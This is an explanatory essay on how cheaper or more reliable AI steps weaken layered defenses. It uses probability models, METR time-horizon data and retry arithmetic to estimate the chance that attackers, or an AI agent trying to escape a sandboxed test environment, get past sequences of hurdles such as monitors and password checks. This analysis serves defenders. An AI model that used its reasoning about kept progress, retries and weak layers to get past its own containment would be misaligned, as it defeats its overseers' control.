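# How cheaper individual steps change the risk posed by long sequences of AI actions

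## Layered defenses and the argument that cheap steps weaken them

Defense in depth is the use of several layers of protection, so that the failure of one layer is not enough to cause harm. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), nuclear engineers and computer security specialists use the principle by name, and people in aviation, chemical plant safety and biosecurity use closely related principles. The paper takes its definition from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which asks for multiple independent and redundant layers so that safety never depends on a single one, however robust.

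Developers of advanced AI have adopted the principle of layered defense. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its approach to safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes layering as a way to make any AI system more robust, because single safeguards still fail. For example, users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

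AI progress may also weaken layered defenses. If AI makes each action in an attack cheaper or more reliable, a series of obstacles that used to stop nearly all attackers may stop far fewer. The loss of protection may be much larger than the change in any one action.

### Layers in a hospital, a company and a test environment

To avoid operating on the wrong side of a patient, a hospital can, for example, adopt a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, have the surgeon sign the correct spot on the patient's body at their first meeting, and have staff check the record and the signature again in the operating room. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists these three checks in its glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model*. Any of them can fail, but the wrong operation happens only if all three do.

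A company that wants to protect its designs from thieves uses several layers of computer security. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) lists the usual ones: passwords, firewalls (filters on network traffic), antivirus programs, systems that flag unusual activity, and permissions that limit what each account may do. An intruder with a stolen password still has to get past the rest.

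The intruder may now be an AI agent, or a person who directs one. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines AI agents as general-purpose AI systems that can plan, act and delegate in pursuit of a goal with little or no human oversight. Unlike a plain chatbot, which produces text for a person to use, an agent can itself run programs, edit files and continue to the next subtask. Developers of agents therefore need containment, which means measures that keep an AI system inside the environment its operators gave it.

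The basic tool of containment is the sandbox. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in the glossary entry *Sandbox* as a restricted, controlled environment in which a program can access only the resources it is authorized to use. A sandboxed program usually has no access to the file system or the network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists sandboxing among the requirements for further progress in agent safety, at a time when agents are spreading quickly and incidents involving them are increasing.

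Developers can put other obstacles behind the sandbox wall, such as a password check or a monitor that inspects the agent's actions. A hurdle is any obstacle that an attacker must pass to reach a goal. A step is one action or subtask, and passing a hurdle may take one step or several. A chain is a sequence of steps that reaches its goal only if every step succeeds. These terms apply both to a criminal using an AI agent to break into a company's network and to an AI system trying to leave a test environment.

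### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered safety compares a system's defenses to a row of slices of Swiss cheese. The psychologist James Reason presented it in *Human error*, a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*. Some defenses are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. All have holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally lead to a bad outcome, but harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

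Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the picture to a pub in 1987. Reason was writing a book about human error and discussing it with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, who began to sketch on a paper napkin. In Reason's recollection, "John started to draw overlapping planes, and I put in the holes." The planes came from the nuclear industry's defense in depth, and Reason's holes added the failures of people and organizations. Rob Lee suggested the cheese image in the early 1990s, and a 1995 book on aviation maintenance made some use of it. Reason then chose it for the journal's medical readers, who knew less about research on human error than people in aviation or nuclear power did.

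A 1961 accident illustrates the model. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. Ee and colleagues recount that the fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and the last, a single low-voltage switch, prevented detonation.

The Swiss cheese model best suits accidents like Goldsboro, where nobody was trying to set off the bomb. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random, and points out that the model draws attention to randomness as opposed to deliberate action. An attacker, unlike a hurried surgeon, looks for the gap in the next check. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, the blogger OscarD (2025) gives this as a reason to doubt layering in general, since an intelligent adversary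 can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. Against such an attacker, how often the holes happen to line up matters less than how many tries the attacker can make and how good each try is.

### Two meanings of "cheaper"

Those are separate quantities, and talk of "cheaper attacks" tends to run them together.

The price per try (c) is the money, computing or time that one try takes, whether or not it succeeds. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) describes a fall in c when it warns that AI can reduce the marginal cost of an attacker's reasoning, of writing malware and of adapting an intrusion as it proceeds. If only c falls, each try is as likely to succeed as before, but the attacker gets more tries for the same budget.

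The success chance per try (p) is the probability that a single try gets past a hurdle. An April commentary in Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos had succeeded on the first attempt in 83% of cases at creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. It added that the model could chain exploits together. The 83% figure measures reliability and doesn't include a price. It also covers only one kind of step, and a hurdle may require several kinds.

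Suppose an attacker must pass five hurdles to reach a goal and has a 10% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing all five in one attempt is then 1 in 100,000. If the chance at each hurdle rises to 50%, the chance of passing all five rises to about 1 in 32. A fivefold increase in the success rate at each hurdle therefore makes the attacker more than 3,000 times as likely to pass them all.

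If the chance of clearing each hurdle stays at 10% and only the price of a run falls, the risk rises more slowly. An attacker who could pay for 1,000 runs at the original price had about a 1% chance that at least one would succeed. At a fifth of the price, the same money buys 5,000 runs, and the chance rises roughly fivefold, to about 5%. By contrast, if the chance of clearing each hurdle rose to 50%, about 31 of the original 1,000 runs would succeed.

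The two changes are not wholly separate in practice. If a hurdle once passed stays passed, an attacker can keep trying one hurdle until they get through, then move to the next. Cheaper tries allow more attempts, which makes the attacker more likely to pass each hurdle eventually.

### The argument in premises

The worry about cheap steps can now take the form of an explicit argument.

1. Harm requires passing a number of hurdles (n) in sequence.
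2. The hurdles are independent: passing one makes passing another neither more nor less likely.
3. AI progress makes every step cheaper or likelier to succeed.
4. Failed tries cost the attacker little, and the defender does not notice them in time.

Therefore, safety falls faster than the cost of a step.

According to the argument, if steps become five times cheaper or five times more reliable, the chance of harm will grow more than fivefold.

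Models of multi-stage attacks ordinarily assume Premise 1. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for instance, treats an attack as an "AND-gate" in which every required phase must succeed, so the chance of the whole attack succeeding is the product of the chances for each phase. But a defended system usually has more than one way in. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes the chance of a breach in *Core Collapse* (2026) as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that the attacker has to complete only one route, so the defender has to cover them all. So n must count the hurdles on the route the attacker takes, and five layers on one route add no protection if the attacker can take another route with two.

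Multiplying 10% by itself five times assumes that the hurdles are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and calculates the chance that an attack succeeds as the product of the chances that each layer misses it, provided that the layers fail independently. Lohn's *Defense in Depth* (2019), an earlier model of layered computer defenses, starts with the same assumption, but calls it a simplification and later relaxes it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* avoids the assumption by defining the chance that each phase succeeds given that all earlier phases have succeeded, though someone then has to estimate those conditional chances.

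The argument assumes that the hurdles are independent. This makes five mediocre hurdles look strong together, but it also means that increases in the chance of passing each one compound. If one flaw opened all five at once, the chance of getting through would rise only fivefold, from 10% to 50%.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the word "every" makes it a strong one. Some steps depend on things that a better model does not speed up. Lohn's 2026 paper gives examples: an attacker who sends a phishing message (such as a fraudulent email that tricks its reader into handing over access) has to wait for someone to fall for it, the network limits how fast stolen files can be transferred, and encrypting a hard drive takes the same time whoever gives the command. The two changes that the premise joins with "or" also have different effects. In the example of the five hurdles, a higher success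 chance at each hurdle was enough to make risk grow by more than the change in a single step, but a lower price by itself was not.

Layers of defense can stop attackers, but they can also slow them down and expose them. Lohn's 2019 paper calls these two uses of layering Blockade and Delay. In a Blockade, the defender counts on at least one layer to hold. In a Delay strategy, the defender expects every layer to fail eventually and relies on finding and removing the intruder first. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that Delay does not work, because the detection chance per try (d) is too low or the defender's response is too slow.

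This matters a great deal when p is small. Every failed run is a chance for someone to notice the attack. An attacker who succeeds once in 100,000 runs fails 99,999 times for each success, compared with 31 times for one who succeeds once in 32.

### The opposing thought

Defenders also benefit from multiplication. Adding a sixth hurdle that attackers get past 10% of the time lowers their success rate from one in 100,000 runs to one in a million, which cancels a tenfold increase in the number of runs. Lohn (2026) uses this effect to argue that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can make up for exponential increases in the number of independent attacks. If that is right, a defender facing many low-cost attacks needs a few more layers, or somewhat better ones, and has no reason to give up on layering.

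Lohn also raised this worry in a December 2025 op-ed in *The National Interest*, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*. It warned that defense in depth may break down against adaptive attackers who operate at large scale, according to the summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works. OscarD goes further and suggests that a sufficiently capable attacker may overcome any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort. On this view, no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out a state's hackers who know of flaws that nobody else has found.

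The disagreement is partly about which quantity changes. Lohn's reassuring result assumes that the number of attacks grows while the strength of each defense stays the same, whereas the five-hurdle example keeps the number of runs fixed and weakens each hurdle. Lohn's 2026 paper also considers the second case and finds that weakening the defenses has the same effect as an exponential increase in the number of attacks.

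## How the chance of finishing a sequence depends on each step

The five-hurdle example multiplies together the chances of passing each step. Suppose an attacker has one attempt at a sequence of n steps, passes each step with probability p, and fails the whole attempt at the first mistake. Over many such attempts, a fraction p pass the first step. A fraction p of those also pass the second, which leaves p × p of the original attempts, and pⁿ remain after n steps. This formula assumes that the steps are independent, that p is the same at every step, and that the attacker cannot repair a mistake. Evidence from AI agents casts doubt on the last two assumptions.

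### How strongly the result responds to p

If p rises by 1% of its value, the chance of finishing all n steps, pⁿ, grows by a factor of 1.01ⁿ. For short chains that is an increase of about n%, such as 5.1% for five steps and 10.5% for ten. Because the gains compound, the increase is well above n% for long chains, and at 100 steps pⁿ becomes 2.7 times as large. Doubling p multiplies pⁿ by 2ⁿ. With five steps, an attacker whose p goes from 0.1 to 0.2 succeeds 32 times as often, in about 1 run in 3,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

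A 32-fold increase can still leave a small risk, as it does here, because the largest multipliers occur while attackers are still very likely to fail. The chance of success rises most in absolute terms when p is already high. With five steps, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 less than doubles the attacker's chance of success, but increases it from 33% to 59%. Since p cannot exceed 1, an attacker who already passes each step 90% of the time can gain at most a further factor of 1.7.

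A hurdle usually takes several steps, and the same arithmetic applies to those steps. If each of the five hurdles takes 20 steps, an attacker who gets past a hurdle 10% of the time has about an 89.1% chance of completing each step, since 0.891 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.1. To get past a hurdle half of the time, the attacker needs a 96.6% chance at each step. The rise from 89.1% to 96.6% would look modest on a test of single steps, but it accounts for the whole 3,000-fold increase in the earlier example.

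The steps in a real chain differ in difficulty, so the chance of finishing is the product of different probabilities. Raising any one of them by 1% raises the product by only 1%. Suppose four steps succeed 90% of the time and a fifth succeeds 1% of the time. The attacker finishes about 1 run in 150, and perfecting the four easy steps improves this only to 1 in 100. The word "every" in Premise 3 matters so much because progress that leaves one difficult step no easier compounds very little.

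### The longest chain an agent can finish

The formula also works in reverse. Instead of fixing the length of the chain and asking for the chance of success, one can fix the chance of success, s, and ask how long a chain the agent can finish. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H = ln s / ln p, where H is the horizon, the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to s. Rounded to whole steps, the horizons are:

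| Success chance per step | Horizon at s = 80% | Horizon at s = 50% | Horizon at s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 693 | 4,603 |

When the chance of failing a step is small, the 50% horizon (the number of steps at which the chance of finishing the whole sequence is 50%) is roughly 0.69 divided by that chance. Raising the success chance of each step from 0.99 to 0.999 is an increase of less than 1%, but it cuts the failure chance to a tenth and so makes the horizon about ten times longer.

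Most published measurements give the horizon at a 50% or 80% success rate, because people who give an agent useful work want it to succeed. An intruder who can easily try again may accept a 1% success rate, and at that rate the same agent can attempt a chain more than six times as long as its 50% horizon.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues derived the horizon formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025). It suggests that bigger models can still be worth their cost when gains on short tests slow. A model needs a step accuracy, p, of 0.5 for a 50% horizon of one step, 0.71 for two steps, 0.84 for four, 0.92 for eight, 0.96 for 16 and 0.98 for 32. Each doubling of the horizon needs only about half as much improvement in p as the one before, so a model's step accuracy can seem to level off while the length of the tasks it can finish grows exponentially.

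### A test with a running sum

The derivation assumes a constant p and no self-correction, and Sinha and colleagues presented it as an illustration. They then tested models on a simple task whose only difficulty was its length. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

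The main experiment used seven models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect at the start.

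Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did. The paper calls this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

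The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning trains these models to get the task right rather than continue the text, or because the models drop their earlier reasoning from the record and so start each turn fresh. Asking models to recheck their previous total was a poor substitute, because the checks used up space and introduced new mistakes.

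In a last test, the researchers gave the models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude's about one in 1,900. Few tests of single steps would detect the difference between these accuracies (99.99% and 99.95%), but it produces a fivefold difference in length. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the results are useful for showing how length depends on step accuracy, not for judging current ability.

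On a smaller model, the researchers generated several answers at each turn and took the most common one, using about as much computing as written reasoning would have needed. This helped only a little, far less than the reasoning did. A lower price of computing can therefore lead to a higher p, but on this task that mostly depended on using the extra computing for longer reasoning rather than for more answers in parallel.

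Adding numbers is very different from breaking into a network, so Sinha and colleagues also looked at whether errors lead to more errors in more realistic settings. They read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. These judgments are rough because it is often debatable which step of a run was wrong.

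### A half-life for AI agents

The largest body of data on longer and more varied tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task typically takes a human. For the first version, the researchers used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and found that the horizon had been doubling every seven months.

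In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a simple rule could explain how success fell with task length in these data. The rule comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given survival so far. If an agent has the same hazard rate in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, its success rate decays exponentially with the task's length, as a radioactive substance does over time. The 50% time horizon is then the agent's half-life.

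This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The chance of finishing an hour's work is the same whether it is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. The half-life determines the whole curve, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

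Ord checked the first of these ratios against METR's figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is about a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of the predicted third. Ord considered this within the margin of error. He also fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents. They matched the results about as well as METR's own curves did, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he noted that he had made no formal comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

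Humans did not follow the rule. In METR's data, they succeeded about half of the time at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at noticing and repairing mistakes. Or the graph may mix strong and weak performers, in which case the strong ones make up most of those who finish long tasks, even if each person has a constant hazard.

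### Failure rates that fall as the task goes on

Ord gave up the constant hazard within a year. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a correction by Gus Hamilton, who had refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which adds a second number, k, to the half-life model. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is 2 to the power −(t/T)ᵏ. When k is 1, this is Ord's original rule. The hazard rises over time when k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine, and falls when k is below 1.

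Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. A more flexible curve always fits better, so the fit alone would not have settled the matter. What persuaded Ord was that every model fell on the same side by a statistically significant margin. With these values of k, the chances of success come out as follows:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k ≈ 0.6) | Humans (k ≈ 0.37) |
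|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On a task ten times as long as the horizon, an agent has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing under the constant-hazard model and about a 1 in 16 chance under the corrected model. A defender who relied on exponential decay to stop attacks of that length would underestimate their chance of success about sixtyfold. On tasks much shorter than the horizon, the agent fails more often than the constant-hazard model predicts.

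The correction also weakens the compounding that the argument about cheaper steps depends on. If progress doubles the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success on the task ten times as long as the original horizon rises 32-fold under a constant hazard, from 0.1% to 3%. With k = 0.6, it rises about two and a half times, from 6% to 16%. So the length of a sequence gives less protection to begin with than pⁿ suggests, but that protection also declines less abruptly as agents improve.

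The falling hazard is an inference from comparing short tasks with long ones, because METR scores each attempt only as a pass or a fail and nobody timed the failures within a run. It does not show that agents become more reliable as they work, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose that an agent passes each step 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. It fails at the first step in half of its runs. The surviving runs are mostly on easy tasks, so only 18% of them fail at the second step, and 11% of the rest fail at the third, even though the agent has not improved.

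METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes such a mixture for an agent based on GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had varied results only on the rest. An agent with an average success rate of 50% can therefore get the same result on every attempt at most tasks, so retrying a failed task may not help.

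This may also explain how the hazard can fall in METR's data even though accuracy fell in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. Every step of their running-sum task was equally hard, so the surviving runs could not be mostly easy tasks, and the researchers kept measuring after the first mistake. The models whose accuracy fell also answered without reasoning first.

METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two nearly coincide in the middle of the range. But the 99% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds 99% of the time, is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

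### METR's newest figures

In early 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributed its width to a shortage of long tasks. The suite had 228 tasks by then. METR (2026) counted 31 that would take a human eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

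The estimate also depends on the choice of curve and tasks. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered it to nine, even though that change could only improve the model's results. This happens because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks.

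Newer models then became too capable for the suite. Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

METR published its latest update, with longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. The doubling time in the same report is roughly 3.6 months.

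If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. An agent attempting a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon has a 0.1% chance of success under a constant hazard, or 6% under the corrected model. Its successor a year later would have a 50% chance. This assumes the trend continues, but METR's estimate of the trend is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

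The horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Models did much worse on those of METR's new tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

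An attack could belong on either side of this gap. Whether an intruder has got past a password check is about as clear-cut as a test result, which suggests the longer horizons apply, but choosing a target in an unfamiliar network takes more judgment. Tests on simulated networks are a better guide to attacks than either set of figures.

### Why human time is only a proxy for steps

Using a time horizon in the formula pⁿ requires converting hours into steps, and there is no fixed conversion rate. METR describes the horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would revise it in several rounds, and they have less to look up. A task that takes a human an hour may take one agent 50 actions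 and another ten.

The human times are also noisy. METR's March analysis suggests that in 80% of cases, a single person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's estimate is within a factor of four. Most of the people timed had little background in the task, like a new employee, so someone who knew the system would need less time for the same steps.

If the time a task takes a human did reflect its number of steps, any increase in that time should make the task harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30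 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR does not regard 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be divided among many workers. Its long tasks are more like tracing a fault in a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of what came before. An attack on several hurdles is somewhat like this, since an intruder uses what they learned at one hurdle to approach the next. But an attack may also include long stretches of repetitive searching, which take a person many hours and add hardly anything to a time horizon in METR's sense.

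### Recovery from mistakes

The formula pⁿ assumes that any error fails the whole task. But an agent that runs its program, sees an error message and fixes the fault can still finish. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right the first time, and notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then ends the run, and the 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Recovery has the same effect here as cutting the agent's error rate to a tenth, but a test that scores only first attempts at single steps would not measure it.

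A measured p therefore means little unless we know what counted as a failure. Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed at the first wrong total, and listed not accounting for self-correction as a limitation of their study. METR scores only the final result, so a run can count as a success even if the agent made mistakes and fixed them along the way. Multiplying a per-step accuracy like Sinha and colleagues' over a long chain will make agents look weaker than they are, at least on tasks where errors are easy to undo.

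Some errors cannot be undone. A failed test delays a programmer by a few seconds, but an agent breaking into a system may lock an account or set off an alarm with one wrong guess, and it cannot reverse that even if it recognizes the mistake a moment later.

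## Repeated tries, kept progress and detection

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The value of the next try depends on whether earlier progress survives the failure and whether the defender noticed the failed attempt. pⁿ leaves out both factors, but Lohn's 2019 and 2026 papers model them. The papers also contain the best argument that layered defenses can withstand many cheap attacks.

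### Many attackers with one run each

In the Blockade model that Lohn set out in 2019, N attackers each make one run at the same n hurdles and pass each hurdle with probability p. A run succeeds with probability pⁿ, so it fails with probability 1 − pⁿ. If the runs are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. The chance L of at least one breach is therefore

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

When L is small, it is roughly N × pⁿ, so it grows in proportion to the number of attackers, and each extra hurdle multiplies it by p.

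Lohn's 2026 paper shows that with five attackers and ten hurdles, the chance of a breach stays at 0.1% even if each hurdle fails 43% of the time. Each additional hurdle with that failure rate lets the defender face about 2.3 times as many attackers at the same risk. Adding 17 hurdles, for a total of 27, is enough to face five million attackers instead of five. A defender who can't add that many could instead improve the original ten until each fails only 11% of the time.

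The model is conservative in giving every hurdle the same p, because equal hurdles are the weakest combination for a given average p. Lohn's extreme example is a pair of defenses, one that stops nobody and one that stops everybody. Their average failure rate is 50%, but no attacker gets past both.

Extra hurdles slow down work, annoy users and cost money. But if the attacker has to make a million times more attacks while the defender has to add 17 more imperfect hurdles, the defender seems much better off.

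The defender needs many more hurdles when p rises. To hold the risk from five attackers at 0.1%, the defender needs ten hurdles if each fails 43% of the time, 17 if each fails 60% of the time, 39 at 80% and 81 at 90%. A rise in p from 43% to 80% thus requires more new hurdles than a millionfold increase in the number of attackers. Lohn's reassurance therefore applies much less to a rise in p than to a fall in c.

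Even a fall in c may raise N by less than it seems, because N counts only independent attempts. A worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) can reach millions of computers, but a defense that stops one copy typically stops them all. Lohn's 2019 paper found that such similarity among attackers greatly reduces the number of hurdles a defender needs.

AI may remove some of this advantage. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues, mostly as a forecast, that agents can vary their methods, adjust when they run into a security measure, and make it cheap to tailor an attack to one victim. In METR's tests, GPT-5 either always passed or always failed most medium-length tasks, which suggests that 1,000 runs by one agent can be worth far fewer than 1,000 independent ones.

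### Starting over or keeping what one has gained

Suppose one persistent attacker faces five hurdles, has a 10% chance of passing each, and must return to the start after any failure. Passing the first hurdle takes ten tries on average. Each attempt at the second hurdle therefore takes eleven tries on average, ten to reach it and one at the hurdle itself. The attacker needs ten such attempts on average to pass it, which makes 110 tries. The same reasoning gives 1,110 tries for three hurdles, 11,110 for four and 111,110 for five.

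In general, the average number of tries needed to get n successes in a row is (p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p), where p is the chance that each try succeeds. Mane (2023) derives an equivalent expression in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*. The result fits the earlier figure of one success in 100,000 runs, because nine runs in ten fail at the first step and a run therefore takes about 1.1 tries on average.

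With kept progress, the attacker stays at each hurdle until it gives way and then moves on for good. Each hurdle takes 1/p tries on average, and n of them take n/p, which is 50 tries in this example. The two situations respond very differently to a better attacker:

| Success chance per try (p) | Expected tries if every failure means starting over | Expected tries with kept progress |
|---|---|---|
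| 0.1 | 111,110 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 3,905 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 6 |

Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the expected number of tries by a factor of 28 if the attacker must start over after a failure, but only by a factor of two if progress is kept. The compounding behind the argument about easier steps therefore applies only when the attacker must start over. The smaller reduction shouldn't reassure a defender, because an attacker who keeps progress needs only 50 tries on average even at p = 0.1, which is little protection.

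Simon (1962) illustrated the difference between the two cases in *The Architecture of Complexity* with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches had 1,000 parts each. Tempus built each watch in one piece, and an unfinished watch fell apart whenever he put it down to answer the phone. Hora made stable units of ten parts, joined ten of these into a larger unit, and made a watch from ten larger units. Simon estimated that with a 1% chance of the phone ringing each time a part was added, Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. The formula for starting over gives a factor closer to 2,000.

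Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who turns the dials blindly has to test about 50 billion billion combinations on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500 tries. The thief can keep progress because he hears when a dial is right and the dial stays right while he works on the others. A defender can remove either condition. If a login page shows only that "the name or password" was wrong, an attacker can't tell whether one of them was right. Wiping a test environment after each run, or changing passwords after a suspicious failure, makes the attacker start over.

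The table also shows that such resets multiply the work by more than 2,000 for an attacker with a 10% chance of clearing each hurdle. They multiply it by about six at 50% and add a quarter at 90%. A defense that relies on making attackers start over therefore loses nearly all of its effect as p approaches 1.

The expected cost of an attack is the price per try, c, times the expected number of tries, so halving c halves the expected cost whether or not the attacker keeps their progress. Whether a cheap AI model or a more capable one makes the attack less expensive depends on whether the defense lets the attacker keep progress. Suppose a cheap model passes each of five hurdles 10% of the time at $1 per try, and a capable model passes each 20% of the time at $10 per try. If the attacker keeps their progress, the attack costs $50 on average with the cheap model and $250 with the capable one.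 If every failure means starting over, the average cost is about $111,000 with the cheap model and about $39,000 with the capable one.

Such choices exist in practice. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared the costs of AI agents on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, but DeepSeek v4 Flash solved tasks most cheaply. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused many tasks, which the comparison counted as failures, so the ranking does not reflect skill alone.

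### Fixed budgets and deadlines

An expected cost applies to an attacker who can keep going until the attack works. Many attackers can't, because their money runs out, a stolen password expires, or the test in which an AI agent is running ends. The risk then depends on the chance of finishing within a limited number of tries, and a lower price can raise that chance sharply.

Take five hurdles again, with kept progress but only a 1% chance per try. The attacker needs 500 tries on average. The chance of success depends on how many tries the attacker can afford:

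| Affordable tries | Chance of passing all five hurdles |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.015% |
| 100 | 0.34% |
| 200 | 5.2% |
| 500 | 56% |
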